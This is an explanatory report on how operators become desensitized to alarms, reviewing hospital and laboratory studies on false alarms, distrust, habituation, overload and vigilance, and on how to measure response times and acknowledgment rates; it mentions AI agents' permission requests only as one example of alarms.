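# Operator Alarm Desensitization: Detecting It from Response Times and Acknowledgment Rates

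## What alarm desensitization is and how it differs from tiredness and overload

Operator alarm desensitization is a decline in a person's response to alarms caused by repeated exposure to them. A desensitized operator answers alarms later than before, or answers fewer of them. An operator is anyone who supervises an automated system and must respond to its alarms, such as a nurse with a bedside monitor, an air traffic controller with a collision warning, or a programmer whose AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) stops to request permission. Hospital staff usually call the problem "alarm fatigue", or "alert fatigue" when the alarm is a message on a computer screen. The word "fatigue" is misleading because tiredness is only one of several things that can slow a response, and probably not the most important.

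On a general ward at a children's hospital in the United States, a nurse looks after two to four patients, some of them on monitors that sound an alarm when heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. The monitor also texts the nurse's phone, but the text gives only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse has to go and see what is wrong and how serious it is. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses on this ward and in the hospital's intensive care unit for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 99.0% on the ward and 87.1% in intensive care needed no action. The researchers gave priority to patients with unusually many alarms, so these percentages may not hold for a typical patient.

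### False alarms and alarms that need no action

An alarm here is any signal a system uses to get an operator's attention. Bonafide and colleagues classified alarms by whether they described the patient correctly and whether anyone needed to respond. An alarm is invalid if it describes the patient incorrectly, for instance because a child's movement disturbed the sensor. It is valid but nonactionable if the reading is correct and nobody needs to respond. It is actionable if it is valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Without "should have led", alarms that staff wrongly ignored would count as nonactionable, and a ward could lower its share of actionable alarms by neglecting its patients.

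| Alarms about a patient's condition | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Valid, no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

Strictly, a false alarm is an invalid one, meaning that the condition it reports is absent. Positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are true. By this definition, it is 75.6% for the intensive care monitors and 38.9% for those on the ward. If only actionable alarms counted as true, the same recordings would give 12.9% and 1.0%. Researchers use the words in both ways, which is why Bonafide and colleagues avoided "true" and "false". In this report, a true alarm is a valid one, whether or not it needs action.

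In the intensive care unit, 95.4% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1.0% were actionable, so a perfect sensor would have removed very few of them. The sensor and its software cause much more of the trouble with heart-rhythm alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days and counted 187 audible ones per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 rhythm alarms against the stored traces and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. Of 168 that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

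### Four processes under one name

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications in search of a common definition and found that many had no formal definition. Their proposed working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitization. This is a fair account of how people use the term, but it groups things with different causes, and those causes predict different timing. An operator's feelings are a poor guide to the cause. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia and found that those who dismissed familiar alerts by reflex often did not feel fatigued, while those who had to work out what an ambiguous alert meant did.

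Habituation is a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus. It does not depend on a judgment about whether the stimulus is reliable. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives a standard explanation. On first exposure, the brain forms a model of the stimulus. It then compares later stimuli with the model and damps its response to those that match. The response should therefore weaken with repetition and recover at least partly after the stimulus has been absent for a while. It should also return at once if the stimulus changes, which psychologists use to rule out exhaustion. In an experiment described in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber, and they did so less and less over half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the rear, responding rose again, which would not have happened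 if the rats had simply been tired.

Some habituation persists after rest. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) added long-term habituation, which can last for hours, days or weeks, to the field's standard list of characteristics. The mathematical model in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* splits the decline in response into a part that fades with time and a part that depends on being back in the same surroundings. If that is right, a nurse who returns to the same ward and monitor after a week's holiday may have recovered less than hoped.

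Learned distrust is a judgment that the alarm source is unreliable. False alarms reduce the operator's confidence in the system until even a genuine alarm gets no response, which Michels and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people respond less to alarms that are often false. Distrust depends more on the proportion of alarms that proved worth answering than on the number of alarms. A monitor that sounded a hundred times and was right every time might produce habituation, but it would give nobody a reason for distrust. Rest should not help either, since it provides no new evidence about the monitor. Recovery should come from experience, such as a run of true alarms or a mistake that shows the harm ignoring one can do. One doctor interviewed by Newton and colleagues described a version of this, in which attention came back after an error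 and then faded again when nothing further went wrong for a long time. Bonafide and colleagues suspected that nurses who had just rescued a patient would answer that patient's next alarms faster, but they saw too few rescues to check.

Habituation and learned distrust both count as desensitization because they come from the alarms an operator has already received. Overload is a separate problem, in which response declines because more demands arrive than the operator can handle at the time. It can affect even a new nurse on the first morning. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes the typical situation, in which one nurse has several patients whose alarms sound together and must decide whom to see first. Response should drop when demands coincide and recover within minutes once they ease, without sleep, a new alarm sound or a better sensor. Interviews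 with nurses in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) are consistent with this, as overload came and went with the patients, the staffing and the nurse's own condition.

Overload is hard to isolate in real records. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined how 112 primary care clinicians in New York responded to on-screen reminders about recommended care. The likelihood of acceptance dropped 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit, but did not vary with the number of patients or visits in a year. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Ancker and colleagues treat the repeats as a source of overload because a clinician must still review and dismiss each one. But repeated reminders should also produce habituation,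 as well as distrust if they were useless the first time, so the finding does not favor one explanation over the others.

The remaining process is loss of vigilance, together with ordinary tiredness. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare but critical events, and the vigilance decrement is its decline with time on the task. The decrement can set in within half an hour even in someone who slept well, so it differs from sleepiness. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) separates it from arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness. The decline should depend on time on the task, not on the number of alarms, and it should affect new signals as much as familiar ones. A break restores vigilance, but someone tired from a long shift or a bad night needs sleep. Time of day alone does not identify tiredness. The junior doctors in Newton's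 interviews reported more alert fatigue late at night and at the end of a shift, but they blamed the end-of-shift fatigue on workload. Some also had trouble at the very beginning of a shift, when they knew too little about the patients to respond well.

### From radar watch to hospital ward

Research on the subject began with operators who had almost nothing to respond to. In 1943 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He simulated the job in a laboratory, using a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Hemmerich and colleagues recount that over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the result in 1948. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate,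 2025), he also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to try harder had no effect. Later experimenters found that response times also lengthen during a watch and shorten again after an interruption.

At a symposium in 1961 the psychologist Donald Broadbent used signal detection theory to ask why watchkeepers miss signals. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. Broadbent suspected that watchkeepers saw as well as ever but had become more reluctant to report. Others soon measured a loss of sensitivity, and the disagreement continues. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that the observer has looked away or is thinking about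 something else. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decrement as unexplained after more than 75 years. The distinction between sensitivity and criterion is useful for studying alarms, but a stricter criterion does not by itself identify the cause. An operator who distrusts an alarm would be expected to raise the criterion, and one who has simply been on watch too long may do so too.

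Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984) addressed the opposite problem from Mackworth's, in which people receive too many warnings. Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called the threat off, and studied how they reacted to the next one. He focused on how a false alarm makes the next warning less credible.

In hospitals, the idea gained official recognition after patients died. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 at a well-known medical center, where a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and no one working on the unit could recall hearing them. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause. On 8 April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, sent them a formal warning, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). It estimated that 85 to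 99 percent of alarm signals need no clinical intervention, and listed 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. ECRI's *Alarm Management as a Patient Safety Goal* (2013) notes that in June 2013 the Commission made alarm management a national patient safety goal for 2014.

The warning drew a lot of attention to the topic, but it is weak evidence about desensitization. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Joint Commission cautioned against drawing conclusions about their frequency. It called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gave no count. It did count more concrete factors: alarms that someone had inappropriately turned off (36 events), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that were not audible everywhere (25) and improper settings (21). Staff may well turn alarms off because they are desensitized, but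 they may also do it to let a patient sleep.

### Why "cumulative" is a separate claim

People who worry about alarm fatigue usually mean an effect that builds up over time, so that a nurse responds worse in the sixth month on a ward than in the first. A slow response on one day does not show this, because it could come from a busy hour, poor sleep, or habituation that will be gone by the next day, or the nurse may have been slow from the start. To show accumulation, a researcher has to follow the same operators for weeks under a comparable load and find a decline that persists after their days off.

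Nurses in the study by Bonafide and colleagues responded more slowly to patients who had produced more nonactionable alarms, but the study was not designed to separate desensitization from tiredness or overload. It counted only nonactionable alarms from the preceding 120 minutes, and its sample was too small to adjust for workload, which may well be high for a nurse whose patient's monitor has sounded eighty times in two hours.

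Two experiments by Vance and colleagues come much closer to isolating desensitization. In the first, 15 people looked at the same computer security warnings on five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The number of times their eyes settled on a warning fell within each session and partly recovered overnight, but the average still dropped from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. In the second, 102 students installed phone apps every weekday for three weeks and saw about five permission warnings a day. Roughly a third of the warnings listed a permission that the students had been told to refuse, such as deleting their photos. They refused 87% of these at the start and 64% at the end. Five warnings a day is hardly an overload, and the decline continued despite breaks overnight and at weekends. Boredom with the task could explain some of the decline, as could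 learned distrust of the warnings, since students who installed a "dangerous" app came to no harm. But refusals fell less among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, even though the apps were just as harmless for them, which suggests that at least part of the effect was habituation.

The clinical evidence is more divided. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which doctors' response rate to on-screen prompts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, they followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and responses probably fell because patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. These results are evidence against the idea that responses to every new alarm decline with use.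 They are weaker evidence against desensitization in general, because each new reminder joined dozens already in use. Clinicians may have already formed a habit of dismissing the old reminders and applied it to the new ones from the start, leaving little room for responses to fall.

Comparing operators with more and less exposure is an easier but worse design. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) describes a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital, in which those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. But the survey relied on self-reports from a single point in time, and the nurses most worn down by alarms may already have cut their hours or left.

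## Why people respond less to alarms that are often false

Learned distrust is probably easier to produce on purpose than the other processes that weaken an operator's response. Experimenters interrupt people's work on a task with alarms, fix the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value), and record how quickly and how often people respond. People generally respond less as this share falls. How much less depends a good deal on how serious the consequences of a mistake are and on whether people have the means and time to check an alarm before acting on it.

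### Slower responses and fewer of them

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly participants responded to occasional warnings while working on a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses, so attending to a false warning took attention away from tracking, which also affected their pay. Participants responded quickly when the warnings' predictive value (the proportion that were true) was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, place the change between 0.39 and 0.25. Getty's participants mostly responded at once when the predictive value was 0.39 or higher, but were mostly slow at 0.25, the lowest value tested.

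So more than half of the warnings could be false without slowing people much. The turning point of 0.39 would probably have been different with other bonuses and penalties, because Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the ones on offer. At middle-to-low predictive values, the response times were bimodal, with a quick cluster and a slow cluster, so an average would fall between the two and describe few actual responses. Someone looking for distrust should expect a growing number of very late responses among the quick ones, and not necessarily a small delay in all of them.

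Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, looked mainly at how often people respond. They gave 138 undergraduates two blocks of a demanding mental and manual task, and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. The alarms also had three levels of urgency, signalled by a green, yellow or red light and a matching sound from an aircraft cockpit. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they could expect to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

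Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), describes an experiment with the same number of students and the same three levels of alarm reliability. Besides reliability, the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task affected how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. These effects were statistically significant but modest.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated railroad-crossing task. In *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*, Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009) showed participants pictures of a crossing with the gate down and the red light on, asked whether they would stop or drive on, and then told them whether they had chosen correctly. The study tested eight predictive values (the share of warnings that were true), from 0.23 to 0.97. Participants chose to stop less often as the warning became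 less reliable, and their rate of stopping tended to match the share of true warnings. The law requires drivers to stop at a lowered gate, but participants still adjusted their choices to the warning's reliability, at least when no real train was involved.

### Probability matching and the policy that pays best

Psychologists use the term probability matching for answering alarms about as often as they turn out to be true. It wastes effort and misses real events, though it can look sensible. Suppose that an operator receives 100 alarms, of which 75 are true, and can't tell which. A matching operator answers 75 of them, roughly at random. About 56 of those are true (75% of 75) and about 19 are false (25% of 75). Of the 25 alarms the operator ignores, about 19 are true and 6 are false. The operator therefore makes 62 or 63 right decisions out of 100, compared with 75 for an operator who answers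 every alarm.

If alarms have a predictive value of *p*, an operator who matches it by answering a share *p* of them makes the correct decision for *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of alarms. Always answering is correct for a share *p*, and never answering is correct for 1 − *p*. The better of these two policies gives more correct decisions than matching at every predictive value except 0, 0.5 and 1, where they tie.

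| True alarms per 100 | Right decisions when matching | Right decisions under the best all-or-none policy | True alarms missed when matching | True alarms missed under the best all-or-none policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.5 | 75 (ignore all) | 19 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 (either) | 25 | 0 or 50 |
| 75 | 62.5 | 75 (answer all) | 19 | 0 |

At 25 true alarms per 100, the policy with the most right decisions is to ignore every alarm, including all the real ones. Few hospitals would accept that, because counting right decisions treats a wasted trip and a missed emergency as equally bad. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the general rule, which weighs each outcome by its value. Let *B* be what the operator gains by answering a true alarm instead of ignoring it, and let *C* be what the operator loses by answering a false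 one instead of ignoring it. On average, answering is then better than ignoring by *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*. This is positive, and answering pays, when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a missed event and a wasted response are equally harmful, the operator should answer alarms with a predictive value above 0.5 and ignore the rest. If a missed event is nine times as harmful, the cutoff drops to 0.1. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies a similar cost-loss analysis to the fable. In that analysis, the shepherd boy should have called out even at a 10% chance of a wolf, which could have made as many as 90% of his calls false. The villagers stopped responding at a false alarm rate of around 67%, apparently without working out what a response was worth to them.

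On the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, 1.0% of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable. At that rate, a nurse with no other information should answer every alarm if missing an actionable one is at least 99 times as bad as making an unnecessary trip to the bedside. It surely is for a child who has stopped breathing, but it may not be for a reading that will lead to a small adjustment of the oxygen supply. A nurse who has just left the room also often has other information about the patient. Going a little later makes the interruption less disruptive and keeps most of the benefit if the problem develops slowly. A low response rate or a late response can therefore be a reasonable reaction to a bad alarm. It can also be reasonable for the operator but bad for everyone else, because the nurse has to make the trips but it is the patient who is harmed when an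 actionable alarm is missed.

### Averages that hide individual strategies

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people match probabilities when they cannot check an alarm. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a checkpoint, and each stayed there for five seconds under a light indicating that the product was sound (green) or faulty (red). The students could send each container for rework or let it pass, gaining two points for a right decision and losing two for a wrong one. At the same time, they solved arithmetic problems for 1.5 points each. Their pay depended partly on their points. In all five groups, the light turned red for 80% of faulty products and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty products were, so the predictive value of the red light ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across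 the groups.

The students practiced on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake. The researchers then told them exactly how many true and false alarms to expect, and the students completed two blocks of 100 containers each. In the second block, they answered about 16% of the alarms when the predictive value was 0.1, and almost all of them when it was 0.7 or 0.9. Predictive value had a large effect, explaining 54% of the variation once other factors were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.54).

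Individual students did not follow probability matching, although the group averages looked like nearly perfect matching up to a predictive value of 0.5. Of the 35 students in the groups at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, 16 ignored at least 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. At 0.7 and 0.9, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every alarm. Even the students with a mixed strategy answered more alarms than matching would predict: 20% at a predictive value of 0.1, 47% at 0.3, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7. The difference at 0.3 could be chance.

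A unit's overall response rate does not show how individuals respond. If a ward answers half of its alarms, every nurse may be answering half, or half of the nurses may have stopped answering, and the two cases call for different remedies. Bliss and colleagues' finding that 90% of participants were matchers also does not hold in general. Bliss later reviewed a set of such experiments and, as Manzey and colleagues report, found all-or-none responding in 0 to 12% of people who could check an alarm and in up to 52% of those who could not.

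Manzey and colleagues suspect that these students answered a random selection of alarms as a compromise, because they were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether. Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) gives this some support. Participants partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment. Botzer and colleagues describe a similar pattern across signal detection research, in which people move their decision threshold in the right direction but not as far as the odds and payoffs justify. If operators are generally this reluctant, one who ignores nearly every alarm either has strong reasons or has stopped judging each alarm individually.

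### What changes when people can check

Real operators can often look at a gauge, a camera or the patient before they act. In their second experiment, with 80 students, Manzey and colleagues added a button that opened a heat image of the container. The image always gave the right answer. Checking it took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic.

Checking was the most common response at every predictive value from 0.1 to 0.7, although the researchers had expected students to check most when the alarm was right about half the time and to skip checking when it was nearly always false. No student ignored as many as 90% of the alarms, and in the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two students ignored more than half in the second block. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when the predictive value was 0.1, compared with 82% when it was 0.7,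 because they checked the less reliable alarms and tended to trust the more reliable ones.

Checking left students less time for arithmetic. Those in the groups at 0.5 and below solved about 61 problems per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A rough calculation from the pay rates suggests that students with the least reliable alarms would have earned more by not checking. At a predictive value of 0.1, ignoring an alarm is right nine times in ten, so a check gained only about 0.4 points on average, while eight seconds of arithmetic earned a little over one point. The students at 0.9 faced the same one-in-ten risk of a mistake if they didn't check, and most of the time they accepted it. Their mistake would have been an unnecessary rework, while a mistake at 0.1 would have let a faulty product through. People seem to dislike misses more than false alarms even when the penalty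 is the same. Manzey and colleagues add that people may also find an error more forgivable if they made it by following the alarm.

The third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. Students checked somewhat less, but the effect was small (a partial eta squared of 0.034), and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students had the eight-second check again, plus a third task of opening and closing valves in a set order. The third task had a much larger effect. At a predictive value of 0.1, students ignored most of the alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, they mostly obeyed the alarm without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

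Learned distrust and overload therefore interact, although they have different causes. Students who knew that 90% of the alarms were false kept checking them when they had time, but stopped when they were too busy. Both the false alarms and the workload contributed, so an observer who saw only the busy session, or who compared only the unreliable alarm with the reliable one, might identify just one of the causes. The students would probably have resumed checking if the third task had been removed, but Manzey and colleagues did not test this.

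### Compliance and reliance

False alarms may also affect what people do while the alarm is silent. The results of Meyer's experiment suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (not acting or checking when it is silent). In principle, compliance should depend on false alarms, which reduce the chance that an alarm is true, while reliance should depend on misses, which reduce the negative predictive value, the chance that all is well when the system is silent. For example, a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives its owner a reason to doubt the alarm, but no reason to check for smoke when it is silent.

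Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place while watching for failures on a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. Each of the 80 trials lasted 30 seconds, and a failure occurred in half of them. One group worked without an alarm. The other three had a spoken alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and they knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

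| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time to a failure with a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

When the miss-prone alarm sounded, people responded as fast as with a perfect one, so misses did not harm compliance. People whose alarm was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with a perfect one, and longer than people who had no alarm. Yet they reported 93% of the failures that the alarm signaled. They probably checked the gauge before they believed the alarm, since they went along with only 35% of the false alarms. In a case like this, the acknowledgment rate would look healthy, and the distrust would show only in the response time.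 In Manzey's first experiment, where nobody could check, people showed distrust by ignoring alarms instead.

Dixon and colleagues used the joystick task to assess reliance, measuring how far the ball strayed in the seconds before any failure or alarm. The false-alarm group had an average error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect alarm or none. The miss-prone group, which had good reason to watch the gauge, averaged 182. The false-alarm group's alarm never missed a failure, so these students had no need to look at the gauge before the alarm sounded, but apparently they looked anyway. The researchers inferred this from the tracking error and did not record eye movements, but they cite an earlier flight simulation with eye tracking in which frequent false alarms also drew people's gaze toward the raw data.

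Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the group with perfect alarms heard 40, so the extra interruptions alone may have disturbed the tracking. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and may make people think the whole system is bad. Or people may have watched the gauge so that they could judge the next alarm more quickly, though if so, it did not make them quicker.

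*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) removed some of these differences. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image and feedback after it, so false alarms and misses were equally visible. When the predictive value of the red cue fell from 0.95 to 0.75, students showed no reliance on the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. The same drop in the green cue's predictive value did not measurably change compliance with the red cue. These results make it hard to attribute the effect to extra noise or unnoticed misses. The system with the less reliable red cue was also worse overall at telling images apart, so the students may have been reacting to its general quality. But the system with the less reliable green cue was also worse overall, and compliance did not measurably change.

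Manzey and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their first experiment, every student in the groups at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 trusted the green light, no matter how many false alarms the red one had produced. But they created more false alarms by making faulty products rarer, which also made the green light right more often, 98% of the time instead of 86%. That improvement could have hidden any harm the false alarms did to reliance. They say they did not design the experiments to settle the question. The evidence that false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance seems stronger, and the evidence that misses damage compliance is weak or absent.

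Misses are not always preferable to false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, studied a cockpit traffic display and found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, while miss-prone systems appeared to impair performance. The right balance depends on how hard the raw data are to read and how much harm a miss would do. Operators who rely less on an alarm check the gauge even when nothing is sounding, which takes attention away from their other tasks. A log of alarms and acknowledgments doesn't record these checks, so someone monitoring operators can't use it to detect the lost reliance.

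### Limits of the laboratory evidence

Most of these participants were students in a single session, and they had little to lose. Manzey's first group earned 7 euros plus a bonus of up to 8. Events were also far more frequent than in most real jobs. Even in the group with the fewest faulty products, one appeared about every three minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for a real emergency. People who get feedback on a hundred alarms in a quarter of an hour can learn the alarm's predictive value quite accurately. A nurse whose monitor gives one important alarm a week has much less to learn from and may judge by the last memorable case.

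Some features of the experiments probably exaggerated the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues penalized a miss no more than a false alarm, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged students to ignore alarms. Professionals who expect to be held responsible for a death may behave differently, and some field evidence counts against a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. Other features probably reduced the effect. Participants could answer an alarm with a click or a key press instead of walking down a corridor, and they could resolve any doubt in seconds with the heat image.

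The most important limit of these experiments is that they don't show a decline over months. People learned how reliable an alarm was, or heard it from the experimenter, and adopted a way of dealing with it within minutes. In Manzey's first experiment, the differences between groups grew somewhat from one 13-minute block to the next, and in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, reliance had already fallen in the first block with cues. If learned distrust were the only process, a new nurse's response should fall while the nurse gets to know the monitors, then level off for as long as the share of true alarms stayed the same. A response that kept falling for half a year while that share stayed constant would need another explanation, such as the habituation that Vance and colleagues found over three weeks of app warnings.

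## Measuring response times and their trend

Distinguishing a response that keeps declining from one that has leveled off requires measuring response times the same way for months. Response time is the time from the start of an alarm to a defined act by the operator. The main difficulties are choosing that act and deciding how to handle unanswered alarms.

### Which act stops the clock

Suppose a monitor sounds while the nurse is in another room. The nurse glances at the phone after 10 seconds, silences the alarm from a central screen after 30 seconds, reaches the patient after 4 minutes and turns up the oxygen a minute later. The response time is 10 seconds, 30 seconds, 4 minutes or 5 minutes, depending on the definition. Desensitization might slow some of these steps but not others.

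The operator's first look at an alarm is the closest measure of attention, but recording it takes a camera or an eye tracker. Acknowledgment, a button press that marks the alarm as seen, is much easier to record because the system logs it. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) used it in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* to study 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. The median time to acknowledgment was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. Staff had to acknowledge a severe alarm by hand at the bedside monitor, so an acknowledgment usually meant that someone was next to the patient. The less severe alarms stopped sounding once the reading returned to normal, but stayed on the system until someone acknowledged them. A quarter of them took more than 878 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes, and in some of those cases staff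 were probably just clearing old alarms.

An acknowledgment also doesn't prove that anyone checked. Philips, which makes patient monitors, describes analyzing the alarm log after a patient's death. Staff had acknowledged all 11 alarms without walking over to the patient. Their times to acknowledgment could still have looked excellent.

For this reason, the hospital studies with video have mostly timed the nurse's arrival. Bonafide and colleagues stopped timing when the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, describe the methods of a larger study by the same group, in which timing stopped when any clinical staff member entered the room or viewed the central monitoring station. The later definition should give shorter times for the same behavior,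 since looking at a central screen takes less effort than walking to the room.

Intervention matters most to the patient, but it doesn't work as the only end point for measuring response times, because on a ward where 99% of alarms need no action, those alarms would have no response time.

It seems best to time several of the operator's acts separately, as *Managing the unexpected* (2025) does with reaction, response and recovery times. If the time to the first look stays constant while the time to arrival grows, the operator still notices the alarms but has started to put off responding to them. For a programmer reviewing an AI agent's work, response time could likewise be measured to when the programmer opens the proposed change or to when they approve it.

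### What to log for each alarm

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Start, end, and how the alarm ended | An alarm that someone silenced differs from one that stopped by itself |
| Type and severity | Operators answer some types much faster, so a change in the mix can look like a change in the operator |
| Times of first look, acknowledgment, arrival and intervention | Each gives a different response time |
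| Who was responsible, who responded, and who was already there | A colleague's quick response says nothing about the operator's own |
| Hours on shift, and other patients or tasks at the time | Tiredness and overload also slow responses |
| Recent alarms, and how many of them needed action | These are the exposure that might desensitize the operator |
| Whether this alarm needed action | A delay matters far more for an actionable alarm |

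Analysts can easily overlook whether someone was already in the room when an alarm sounded. Of the 2,130 potentially critical alarms in the first video study, 945 sounded while the nurse or another clinician was present. Counting these as instant responses would have made the nurses look much faster than they were, so Bonafide and colleagues left them out.

Ordinary hospital logs often don't record why an alarm ended. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* could not determine response times for this reason, so it analyzed how long alarms lasted instead. Duration is a poor substitute for response time because a short alarm may mean that a nurse responded quickly or that the patient's reading recovered without help.

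Even a log that records why an alarm stopped can mislead. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, the monitors distinguished alarms that staff had silenced from those that resolved by themselves, and classed 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms as resolving by themselves. But the log did not show whether a nurse had first turned up the oxygen or repositioned the baby, so some of these alarms may have stopped because a nurse corrected the problem, which is a better response than silencing the alarm.

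Video fills most of these gaps, but it is expensive and slow to review. MacMurchy and colleagues put the cost of their study at $171,550, or $311 per recorded hour. They spent an average of 66 seconds per alarm finding out who had responded and how quickly, in addition to 54 seconds judging whether the alarm was valid and actionable. This rules out using video to follow a whole staff over months. It is probably more useful for checking a small sample of automatically logged times against what people did.

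### Alarms that stop before anyone responds

Most monitor alarms are brief. In a Kenyan neonatal unit described in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. If response time is measured up to acknowledgment, an alarm that ends after 20 seconds without being acknowledged has no response time in the log, but the response would have taken longer than 20 seconds. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Censoring also happens when the recording or the shift ends while an alarm is still unacknowledged.

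Leaving out alarms that stop before the operator responds makes the average response time too low, because the omitted responses would more often have been slow. An alarm is more likely to stop during a ten-minute wait than during a five-second one.

A cutoff has a similar effect. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues studied a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017). They counted a response only if the nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. When the nurse was elsewhere, this happened for 26% of critical alarms, with a median response time of 55 seconds. That median covers only the alarms nurses answered in time. The median for all these alarms must be more than 90 seconds, since nurses had answered only about a quarter by then. If nurses answered 13% in time instead of 26%, the median among answered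 alarms might not change.

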